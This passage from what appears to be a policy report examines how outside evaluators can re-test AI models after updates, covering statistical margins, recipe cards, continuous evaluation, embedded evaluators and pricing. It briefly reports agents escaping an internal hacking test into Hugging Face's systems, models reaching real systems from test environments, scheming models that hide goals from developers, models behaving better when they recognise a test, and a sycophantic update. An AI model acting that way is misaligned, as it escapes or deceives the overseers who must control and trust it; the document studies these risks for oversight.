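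The simplest correction is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the suites, so that each of ten suites has a rate of 0.5%. Each suite then needs about 1,700 independent items per version, instead of 900, to detect the same rise from 2% to 4%.

Kübler and colleagues offer three ways of combining suites into one decision. The first pools the questions from all suites, which works well when the model has become slightly worse at everything. The second takes the suite with the clearest decline and calculates how often chance alone would make the worst suite look that bad. The third, Fisher's method, combines the results of the separate tests and is a compromise between the other two. One compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B looked fine under the first method, since chance would produce its decline 21% of the time, but the figure for its worst suite was 1.4%. The second method is probably the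 most useful for safety, because a modification can weaken refusals without changing anything else.

Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If a version must pass every suite, adding suites makes a good version more likely to fail, but doesn't make a bad one more likely to pass. Suppose an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten suites. Its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so a contract that treats every failed non-inferiority test as proof of harm would block many harmless updates. With a 2% failure rate and a two-point margin, an 80% chance of passing each suite requires about 600 independent items per suite. Raising that chance to 98% requires about 1,340 items per suite and gives the model an 82% chance of passing all ten.

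### Gradual drift

If each refresh in Change C may score up to one point below the previous version, the model can end the quarter twelve points below the baseline. A strict non-inferiority test would stop most refreshes that lose a full point, because a version exactly at the margin passes only about 5% of the time. But with enough items, twelve refreshes that each lose half a point would all pass, for a total loss of six points.

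Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can build up over a series of approved changes. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software, with a five-point margin for acceptable loss of accuracy. Each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they had started.

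Comparing updates only with the original has a different weakness. In a second simulation, the software improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software had improved, the original was so easy to beat that the rule behaved much like one that approved every update. Rules that compared each update with every approved version and adjusted for the number of tests prevented the steady decline in the first simulation and kept performance much more stable in the second.

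These are simulations of simple classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to any score. Comparing each refresh with both the baseline and the latest approved version, as manufacturers do under the FDA's change plans, also stops the developer from quietly giving up an improvement that customers rely on. The test items should stay comparable over time because, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), methods that control errors over a long series of updates depend on the data coming from the same population throughout.

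### Testing a recipe instead of one model

Results vary between training runs as well as between repeated tests of a single model. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, one recipe produced a failed model about one time in five. They define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except chance, including the base model, data, procedure and software. A report on one finished model therefore describes only one of the models its recipe could produce. In the published documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, they found results from more than one training run for only three models, and no figures for how often runs fail.

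They propose a "recipe card" that fills this gap. Before training, the developer fixes a minimum score, the share of failed runs it will tolerate, the acceptable risk of wrongly approving the recipe, and the number of runs. It then counts every run, including those it would normally discard, and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. The recipe passes if that limit is within the tolerance. If no run fails, the number of runs needed is

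*N* ≥ log(acceptable risk) / log(1 − tolerated failure rate)

When both figures are 10%, this gives 22 runs, because a recipe that fails one time in ten would produce 22 good models in a row slightly less than 10% of the time. When both are 5%, it takes 59 runs, and when both are 1%, it takes 459. Five runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 37%.

Choi and colleagues compared this rule with the common practice of looking at the average. Their models had between 110 million and 14.8 billion parameters. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) was below 70%. The average was at least 70% for 27 of the 36 recipes, but 15 of those 27 failed in more than one run in ten. Nine recipes were approved by recipe card, none of them among those 15. They also made each decision using about half of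 the runs and checked it against the rest. Recipes approved on their average exceeded the tolerated failure rate nearly half the time, compared with 0.6% for those approved by recipe card.

Because of this caution, some good recipes don't pass. One recipe failed in three of its 59 runs, or 5%, but the upper limit on its failure rate was 11%, so Choi and colleagues recorded the claim as "not established". They distinguish this from a finding that the recipe is bad.

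Repeating Change B 22 times may be practical because fine-tuning on 5,000 dialogues is a small job. The developer could run the harmful-request suite on each resulting model, and the evaluator could repeat a few of the runs. Choi and colleagues note that no outsider can confirm that the developer counted every run, but a few repeats that fail far more often than the card allows would be strong evidence against the card.

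The method is much harder to apply to Change C. A frontier developer is unlikely to train 22 versions of a weekly refresh to release one. Each refresh also uses new data, which makes it a new recipe that may fail far more often than the old one. Even if the parties treated all the refreshes as runs of one recipe, three successful screenings would show only that the failure rate is probably below 54%. Twelve would lower that bound to 17%. A recipe card is therefore most useful for deciding whether to include a fine-tuning procedure in the change plan.

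### What to fix before testing

*Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same scoring rules and graders for every version, checking automated graders against human judgement, and balancing the number of items and trials against the budget. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so the contract must do that. For the harmful-request suite in the invented example, the terms might be as follows.

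| What to fix | Possible terms |
|---|---|
| Items | 900 independent requests, the same for both versions, and another 900 that the developer has not seen |
| Settings | The same temperature, token limit, serving software and grader version; the evaluator reruns the baseline snapshot beside the new version |
| Margin | At most two points more failures than the baseline, and at most two points more than the latest approved version |
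| Number of runs | One answer per item from each version, with all results counted |
| Escalation | One further test on the reserved items if the first is inconclusive, then a targeted re-evaluation |

The evaluator can measure a suite's noise by running the baseline several times before the developer changes anything. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) used three runs for each of its eight baseline settings and assumed the noise stayed the same for most of the modified agents. That saves money, but the parties should check the assumption if a modification makes the model's answers less consistent.

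The escalation rule needs the most care, because many results will fall between a clear pass and a clear failure. If the upper limit is below two points, the evaluator approves the version on this suite. If the measured worsening is more than two points, the evaluator goes straight to a targeted re-evaluation. For anything in between, the evaluator runs one more test on the reserved items, and moves to the targeted re-evaluation if the upper limit is still not below two points.

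A second attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) recommends adjusting for repeated looks at the data. Here the parties can do so by lowering the error rate allowed in each test from 5% to 2.5%, which changes 1.645 to 1.96 in the formula.

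## Continuous evaluation between full assessments

The plan for the invented model leaves weekly refreshes untested for up to three weeks. Continuous evaluation narrows that gap by running cheap automated suites on every version and expensive tests only when something looks wrong. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), who study how public law can govern AI, argue for ongoing evaluation over occasional tests. The hard part is using the weekly results to make decisions about a report that customers still rely on.

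### The working sequence

Each modification goes through four steps.

1. The developer records the modification in a shared log before releasing it.
2. The automated suites run on the new version and on the baseline snapshot.
3. Software compares the results with the margins the parties agreed.
4. If every suite passes, the earlier findings stand. If one fails, the evaluator starts a larger re-evaluation or marks the affected findings as expired.

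SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI security tests, bases its proposed change log on how companies manage changes to live software. Each entry records which version ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what changed. The developer logs every change, so nobody has to decide at this stage whether a change is important.

The developer has the new version first, so it would normally run the suites and send the evaluator the full answers as well as the scores. Running six suites a week produces 72 comparisons a quarter, so the parties need stricter error rates than for a single screening, or chance alone will cause several false alarms.

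Suppose the sixth refresh gives harmful answers to 45 of 900 requests, compared with 18 for the baseline. The increase of three percentage points exceeds the two-point margin, so the model goes straight to a targeted re-evaluation. In the meantime, the parties mark the claim about weapons instructions as "under review", because it rests on that suite. Under the original plan, the evaluator would not have tested the model again until week 8.

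*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a suite can fail because of an ambiguous task or a broken harness, rather than a worse model. Running the baseline snapshot at the same time helps to separate these cases, because if the old version's score has also fallen, the test has probably changed.

The evaluator should keep a log too, since its own mistakes can undermine old results. One question in SC Media's commentary is whether an evaluator that finds a badly configured harness three months later could tell a customer which test runs were affected. This was a practical problem in 2026, when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models using third-party test environments had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in a test by Irregular, one of the evaluators that Hurel and colleagues list. Irregular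 later traced the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. A contract can require the evaluator to tell every affected client about such a fault and repeat the tests.

### Validity conditions and expiry

Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically once the conditions for their validity no longer hold, so they match the type of check to how fast each thing changes. Auditors would periodically assess slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth. Major events, such as new releases and serious incidents, would trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including the public interface's behaviour and the system's configuration.

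This proposal leaves the wording of the conditions to the parties. If a finding holds only for one exact snapshot, the hypothetical report would expire every week and customers would soon ignore the notices. If it holds until a "material" change, the developer can keep it in force by calling every change immaterial. The best conditions are specific enough that both sides would agree on whether the finding still holds. The conditions for the claim about weapons instructions might be as follows.

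| Condition | How the parties check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is the one the evaluator tested, or a later one that passed the agreed tests | Log | Expired |
| Harmful answers stay within two points of the baseline | Weekly suite | Under review |
| The model has no new tools or user groups | Log | Under review |
| Nobody has published a reliable way round the filter | The evaluator watches for reports | Under review |
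| The last expert red-teaming was less than six months ago | Calendar | Expired |

The fourth condition is necessary because a finding can go out of date even when the developer has logged no changes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts outside developments, such as new software for building agents and new ways to get round safeguards, among its reasons for testing a model again. Its examples of significant changes by the developer include longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, and a new service for customers to fine-tune the model.

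Some of the assumptions behind a finding are too broad to check every week. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should make developers identify and justify their assumptions, such as that they have considered every important threat, that their test tasks are good proxies for the real danger, and that they have drawn out the model's full capability. They add that many of these assumptions can't yet be well justified. No software will detect when one of them fails, so the evaluator has to reconsider them at each full assessment.

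Letting a finding expire is useful only if the people relying on it find out. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat unreleased snapshots as confidential, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such terms, even a notice that a finding no longer covers the latest version might need approval. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance that the evaluator may publish a short notice stating the claim, its new status and the date, without giving a reason.

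### When the provider changes the model and the customer has no log

Customers rarely see a developer's log. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines what happens to a fairness audit when the audited organisation only rents its model. Facchini simulated a venture capital fund in which a language model reads a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decides whether to invest and how much. Within each study, he varied the founder's gender, origin and university but kept the pitch the same, apart from deliberate changes of industry. He tested models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 calls in total.

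A year later, two of the four models in the first round had been retired and a third was no longer available through the route he had used. The fourth was still sold under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favoured founders from elite universities, though the premium had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The successors to the retired models showed the same preference to different degrees. One showed it in whether it invested instead of how much, so an audit of investment amounts alone could have missed it.

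The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders received more in all 16 model runs over the three rounds. In October Facchini tested six models on six pitches, and the effect appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from one model.

Facchini explains this with a theory he calls "evidence anchoring". How long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. The preference for elite universities seems to belong to the class, so it survives when a provider replaces one model with another. A measurement of that preference applies only to the model tested, and it can expire through "product drift", when the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name, or through "version drift", when the model stays the same but the provider alters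 its infrastructure, filters or default settings.

The year-long comparison covers one model, whose name didn't change, and one task, so it can't show how quickly audits usually go out of date. A premium that falls by a fifth also may not change a regulator's verdict. But the study is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Some rules effectively assume it won't. In New York City, for example, an employer can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. The providers in the study promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check.

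He recommends that organisations continuously check the models they use, that changes to a model trigger new audits, and that providers announce those changes and attach a version record to every response. The version record would be especially useful in an agreement on re-evaluation, because a customer could match each answer to a report. The record would have to identify the filter and settings as well as the weights to reveal version drift.

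### Detecting a change from outside

Without such a record, an outsider can send a model the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Projects such as stampr-AI look for a "fingerprint", a pattern in the answers that should stay the same until the model changes. Because the answers vary randomly, the method compares how often each one appears on different dates.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question half the time, and after an unannounced change it does so 60% of the time. The formula for comparing two failure rates also gives the number of answers needed here, except that 1.96 replaces 1.645 because the share could move in either direction:

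*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

About 385 one-word answers on each date, which are cheap to collect, therefore give an 80% chance of noticing the change. If the share moves only from 50% to 52%, the same chance requires about 9,800 answers on each date. A good fingerprint uses questions on which the model's answers are closely split, because small modifications can shift the split. These questions are often poor tests of safety, so the fingerprint and safety prompts should be separate.

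Answers to finely balanced questions can also change for reasons that are not meant to affect behaviour, such as the different hardware and serving software in the Amazon experiment. An outsider can estimate this background variation by repeating the test several times over a few days, but a provider that constantly moves requests between different machines will still be hard to monitor.

Facchini cites two earlier studies with different results. One team queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found that their handling of mathematics, code and sensitive questions had changed greatly between the two months, though OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Another team compared an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on 18 biases in managerial decisions and found largely consistent responses. A fingerprint could well have changed in both cases, since it shows that something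 is different but not whether the difference matters to a particular customer.

An outsider's alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to ask questions. The contract could give the developer a few days to point to the matching entry in the log. If there is no entry, the findings that depend on the model's weights or settings would go under review until the evaluator has run the automated suites. The outsider should keep the prompts private, since a provider that knew them could route those prompts to the old version of the model.

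### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could read the log as the developer writes it and notice changes the developer forgot to record. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly promised to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), six companies then signed a White House document that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

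Outside experts quickly tried to define what such a promise should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, several evaluators with different expertise, and protection from retaliation. It also calls for evaluators to be independent of the company, keep editorial control and disclose the limits of their access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. The European Commission's AI Office has also asked experts for advice, through the Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on the subject.

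Anthropic chose its first partner within days. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. The company acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

Publication soon became a point of dispute. Two unnamed people told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and doesn't seek approval over whole reports.

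On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run in the first phase |
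| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also see the terms as a retreat. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask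 to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The pilots are also a poor substitute for re-evaluation. They last weeks or months, while the invented developer makes fourteen changes every quarter and will keep making them after the evaluators leave. They concentrate on training and internal use, so a looser filter in a released product, as in Change A, could fall outside the scope of all four pilots. An agreement that relies on embedded evaluators should specify which released products they cover, how long they stay, and whether they can start a re-evaluation themselves.

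Even complete access produces evidence only when someone uses it to test a claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes organising the work around safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. Hearing of no attempts while working in the office is weak evidence for this claim. An evaluator who searches a known share of the records with a tested method can state what the search would probably have found.

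Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The same rule would work well for continuous evaluation, where a report should list the versions and log entries that the evaluator couldn't check.

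### Testing during training

Most outside testing has covered the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Its main example is a summer 2026 incident that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

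Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more technical argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developers. A scheming model can pass a final test if it chooses carefully when to misbehave and if evaluators don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. The same tendency may be visible earlier in training, before further training removes the signs without removing the goal. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. It proposes three kinds of assessment:

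- In checkpoint evaluations, the evaluator tests versions saved during training, or sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run and gets the transcripts back.
- In data inspections, the evaluator examines training examples, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and records of what the model did in them.
- In process reviews, the developer documents each time it intervened in training, what it had observed and what it did in response.

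Data inspections expose the most valuable secrets, so Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently and sharing only the training data used between them. This would suit the weekly refreshes in Change C. If the fifth refresh passes and the sixth fails, the evaluator needs to examine only one week of training data.

Apollo doesn't expect the assessments to delay releases, because evaluators can work while training continues. But it intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea. It also concedes that nobody has yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge outside experiments, which makes it hard to know whether a test for one works. There is a stronger case for using checkpoint evaluations to explain an ordinary loss of refusals, because evaluators can already measure that loss.

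### What repeated suites miss

Running the same test suite more often does not widen the range of failures it can detect. For example, running OpenAI's tests more often would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o. Harm can also shift to something the tests don't measure. Facchini cites research on ride-sharing platforms where researchers had documented discrimination in drivers' first responses to requests. After the platforms changed what drivers could see before accepting a trip, the researchers no longer found discrimination in those responses, but they found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

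The format of a test can hide a problem too. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A user can start with a harmless question and gradually change the context. Evaluators of agents have to study every step as well as the result, because the agent may have taken a shortcut. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, reports that evaluators struggle to inspect the large volume of records agents produce. Some use other AI agents to search the records, but these tools make mistakes and need testing themselves.

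Fixed suites also become targets. Manheim notes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often aim, at least implicitly, for better scores on tests they know, even when the questions stay out of the training data. Weekly results make this easier, because a developer that adjusts its training after every failed suite will gradually fit the model to the suite, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Process reviews would help by showing how often a test result led to a change in training.

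A simpler check uses questions the developer hasn't seen. If harmful answers fall from 2% to 0.5% on the familiar items but stay at 2% on equally difficult new ones, most of the improvement probably doesn't extend beyond the familiar items. The evaluator can replace some items each quarter, as long as it also runs the replacements on the baseline snapshot. New questions don't solve every problem. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that models can increasingly recognise that they are being tested and sometimes behave better as a result.

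The evaluator needs some time that the plan leaves unassigned, to look for failures that nobody has thought to test. A few days of expert work each quarter, perhaps covered by a retainer, would let it follow up customer complaints and turn any new failure into a test suite. The evaluator should also run that suite on the baseline snapshot, since the fault may have been there from the beginning.

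## Pricing re-evaluation when changes have no clear boundaries

In the invented example so far, each suite has had a fixed price and each change has had a known list of suites to run. Real prices are harder to fix in advance because an evaluator can estimate what one test will cost, but not how many changes the developer will make or how many results will require more testing.

### What the price of a suite pays for

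The table below splits the $40,000 price of one agentic suite into seven parts and shows how each might change when the evaluator repeats the suite on a modified model. All the amounts are invented.

| Component | What it covers | First run | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | Tokens and rented computers | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Engineering | Building and repairing the harness | $9,000 | $2,000 |
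| Elicitation | Trying prompts, tools and token limits | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert time | Reading transcripts and checking scores | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Secure facilities | Isolated computers and vetted staff | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Reporting | Writing up the results and agreeing redactions | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Reserved capacity | Keeping people and machines free | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $40,000 | $31,000 |

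Model use doubles in a repeat evaluation because the evaluator runs the baseline snapshot beside the new version. Engineering costs fall because the harness already exists. Elicitation is the hardest cost to predict, since an evaluator can always try one more prompt. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how evaluators improve elicitation through repeated attempts. The evaluator can't skip this work in a repeat, because prompts that suited the old version may not bring out everything the new one can do.

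Running the same suite again on the same version takes little beyond model use and some expert time, so the nine runs that a small change can require would cost much less than $360,000. With the amounts in the table, the first repeat costs $31,000 and eight more add $64,000 in model use, for a total of $95,000 plus the time experts spend on the extra transcripts. A price list should therefore have a separate, lower price for additional runs. The calculations below use the baseline prices for simplicity, so they probably overstate the cost of repeats.

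### What published figures leave out

The best published figures cover only computing costs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which reuses data from that project, puts the median cost of running one agent on its selection of the benchmarks at roughly $800. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one pass through a related benchmark with images costs more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists.

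Compared with these sums, $40,000 for one suite looks extravagant, but the sums exclude staff time. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built a common harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At an assumed $5,000 a week, setting up nine would cost $45,000, more than the computing for all 21,730 attempts. Building the harness was also a large engineering project, although other evaluators can now use it for free.

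Kapoor and colleagues paid for expensive runs on a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard one agent's results because they found a data leak in that agent. OpenAI also removed a setting from its programming interface, which broke several of their agents. A contract should specify who pays in such cases. It seems fair for the evaluator to pay for the consequences of its own faulty harness, and for the developer to pay for repairs after it changes the interface.

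An evaluator can cap computing costs in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematical problems. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, so a full run can't cost much more than $20,000 in computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within these limits. Further attempts by Epoch AI, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, brought the number solved to five and the total computing bill to more than $220,000.

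Every recorded solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, and one cost $1,384. A spending limit makes the price predictable but restricts what the evaluator can find, so the report should state the limit next to the score. Re-evaluations should use the same limit as the baseline so the scores remain comparable, and the parties can price a larger-budget test separately.

A small pilot does not always produce a reliable quote. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that sampled costs may not reflect the cost of running an agent on the full benchmark, because how often agents inspect files, run tests and retry varies by task. *EarlyEval* tries to reduce the cost by predicting an attempt's outcome and stopping it early. This method preserved agents' overall success rates on three benchmarks, but a predictor trained on other agents could misjudge a modified model that fails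 in a new way. Early stopping is therefore safer for routine capability tests than for finding unexpected behaviour.

Prices also change quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the price of running the newest models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. If the developer replaced its model with a new frontier model after a year, the $4,000 of model use in the invented suite could rise to between $12,000 and $72,000, and the higher figure is more than the price of the whole suite.

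Weekly refreshes of one model probably won't follow this trend, though a refresh that makes the model reason for longer would also raise the bill. The evaluator's simplest protection is to charge for model use at cost, separately from the fixed fee, or to get free access from the developer for agreed tests.

### Why changes are hard to count

A fee per change requires a way to count changes. Suppose the developer edits four sentences of the system prompt on Tuesday, retrains the refusal filter on Wednesday and releases a refresh on Friday. That could count as six changes, three changes or one weekly release. The engineers have no technical reason to prefer one count, but the total fee depends on which is used.

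The effects overlap as well. If Friday's version fails the harmful-request suite, the cause could be the prompt, the filter, the refresh or some combination. Each part of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial separately. To separate the effects of three changes completely, the evaluator would have to test all eight combinations of old and new parts. It already has results for two, the baseline and Friday's version. Running one automated suite on the other six, at $5,000 each, would cost $30,000. With ten overlapping changes, there would be 1,024 combinations.

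The evaluator also can't know the cost of evaluating a change until it has tested it. A refresh that passes costs $30,000 to screen, while one that fails may need agentic suites, expert time and a search for the cause. UMass Chan Medical School confirms a separate fee before each reassessment, but that fee can't include extra work identified only after testing.

Test runs are much easier to count than changes, because each run has one model version, one test suite and one date, and both parties can find it in the evaluator's records. Months are even easier to count. Parties who price by test run or by period can use the change log to decide which tests are due without agreeing on how many changes it contains.

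### Four ways to charge

The choice of fee affects how each side behaves as well as who pays for unexpected work.

| Fee | Who bears the risk of overrun | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per change | The evaluator | The developer combines changes; the evaluator avoids extra tests |
| Fixed fee by class of change | The evaluator within a class; the developer if the change moves to a higher class | The developer calls changes minor; the evaluator calls them major |
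| Hourly rate with a cap | The developer up to the cap; the evaluator above it, if it must finish the work | Slow work well below the cap and shortcuts near it |
| Retainer | The developer for unused time; the evaluator for agreed work that takes longer than expected | The developer asks for unnecessary tests; the evaluator does as little as the contract allows |

A fixed fee per change appeals to finance departments, but it can seriously weaken safety by discouraging the evaluator from running extra tests. Suppose that one refresh in ten needs a further $120,000 of agentic tests after its $30,000 screening. The evaluator can break even by charging $42,000 for each refresh, but it must pay the $120,000 itself each time it decides to run the extra tests. If the developer pays for those tests separately, the evaluator can instead profit from running unnecessary ones. Fixing margins and escalation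 rules beforehand reduces both incentives, because the evaluator no longer decides case by case whether to run the extra tests.

Fees set by class of change are easier to defend if the class determines which tests are run. A $30,000 fee for six automated test suites is tied to work the evaluator can deliver, while the same fee for a "minor update" leaves the parties to argue about what counts as minor.

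An hourly rate suits investigations, such as one into why the sixth refresh answers more harmful requests than the fifth, because nobody can reliably estimate the hours in advance. The contract has to specify what happens if spending reaches the agreed cap before the evaluator has an answer. Forcing the evaluator to finish at its own expense encourages a hasty conclusion, but letting it stop allows the developer to end an awkward investigation by refusing to raise the cap. A sensible compromise is to let the evaluator stop, provided that it lists the unfinished tests and the affected findings stay under review.

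A retainer pays for the evaluator's time rather than for results, so the number of changes doesn't affect the price. Unlike the other fees, it also ensures that the evaluator's specialists are available if a refresh fails. The retainer should include a minimum schedule of tests. Otherwise, a quarter with no reported problems might mean that the model was stable or that the evaluator did very little.

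### A working price list for encryption

Makers of encryption products have for years paid for re-evaluation according to the class of change they make. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data and manages keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run a programme that checks such modules against a security standard, now called FIPS 140-3. The manufacturer hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report.

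When the manufacturer changes a validated module, the laboratory submits the new version under one of twelve categories. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) defines the categories, and NIST publishes the fees, in force since January 2026. Six of the categories have fairly close counterparts in AI.

| Category | What changed | NIST's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Contact details or grammar in the documentation | $0 |
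| Non-security-relevant | Code that has no bearing on the security requirements | $2,500 |
| Operational environment | The platform on which the module runs | $2,500 |
| Vulnerability | A security fix for a publicly listed flaw | $2,500 |
| Update | Less than 30% of the security-relevant items | $5,500 |
| Full submission | A new module or a larger change | $16,000 to $19,000 |

These fees pay only for NIST's review. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* tells manufacturers to ask each laboratory for its prices, so the public schedule doesn't show the total cost of a revalidation. The Canadian partner charged no fees as of the April 2024 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*.

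The programme charges for each submission, which solves the problem of counting changes. A manufacturer can make twenty internal changes and submit one new version, but government buyers can't treat the versions in between as validated. An AI developer that updates a live product every week would have to either submit every update or accept that most versions have no current evaluation.

NIST charges $2,500 even for a change that is supposedly unrelated to security. The laboratory must still check the manufacturer's documents, identify any requirements the change could affect and run the tests linked to them. AI contracts should include a similar fee, because somebody has to check a developer's claim that an update is immaterial. NIST charges the same for a change of platform, and the laboratory must repeat the full set of regression tests although the module is essentially unchanged. The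 nearest AI equivalent is OpenAI's faster serving software for GPT-5.2, which did not change the weights.

NIST charges an extra $1,000 to $4,000 for overruns, depending on the category and security level. It does so for reasons such as unusual complexity, inconsistent documents and too many rounds of questions, which it reviews with the laboratory before applying the charge. An AI agreement could include a similar surcharge for cases where the developer's change log is incomplete and the evaluator has to work out what changed.

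A high re-evaluation fee may discourage developers from making repairs. Under the previous standard, NIST charged nothing to review a fix for a publicly listed vulnerability. *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that the waiver was meant to encourage manufacturers to patch. The fee under the current standard is $2,500, which is unlikely to deter a large company, and NIST still advises manufacturers to fix a known risk quickly and then seek expedited validation. An AI developer facing a $180,000 re-evaluation after every change to its filter might well delay a repair, so the contract should allow urgent safety fixes to go live before they are tested and discount the tests that follow.

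NIST's fees have also risen unevenly. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, a full submission at the lowest security level cost $6,000 in October 2016, $10,000 in 2023, $14,000 in 2024 and $16,000 in 2025. The fee for the highest level rose from $15,000 in 2016 to $19,000 now. NIST reserves the right to change the schedule as its operating costs change. Parties to a two-year AI agreement should also set a date for revising the price list, because with fixed prices one of them may be losing money on every test by the end.

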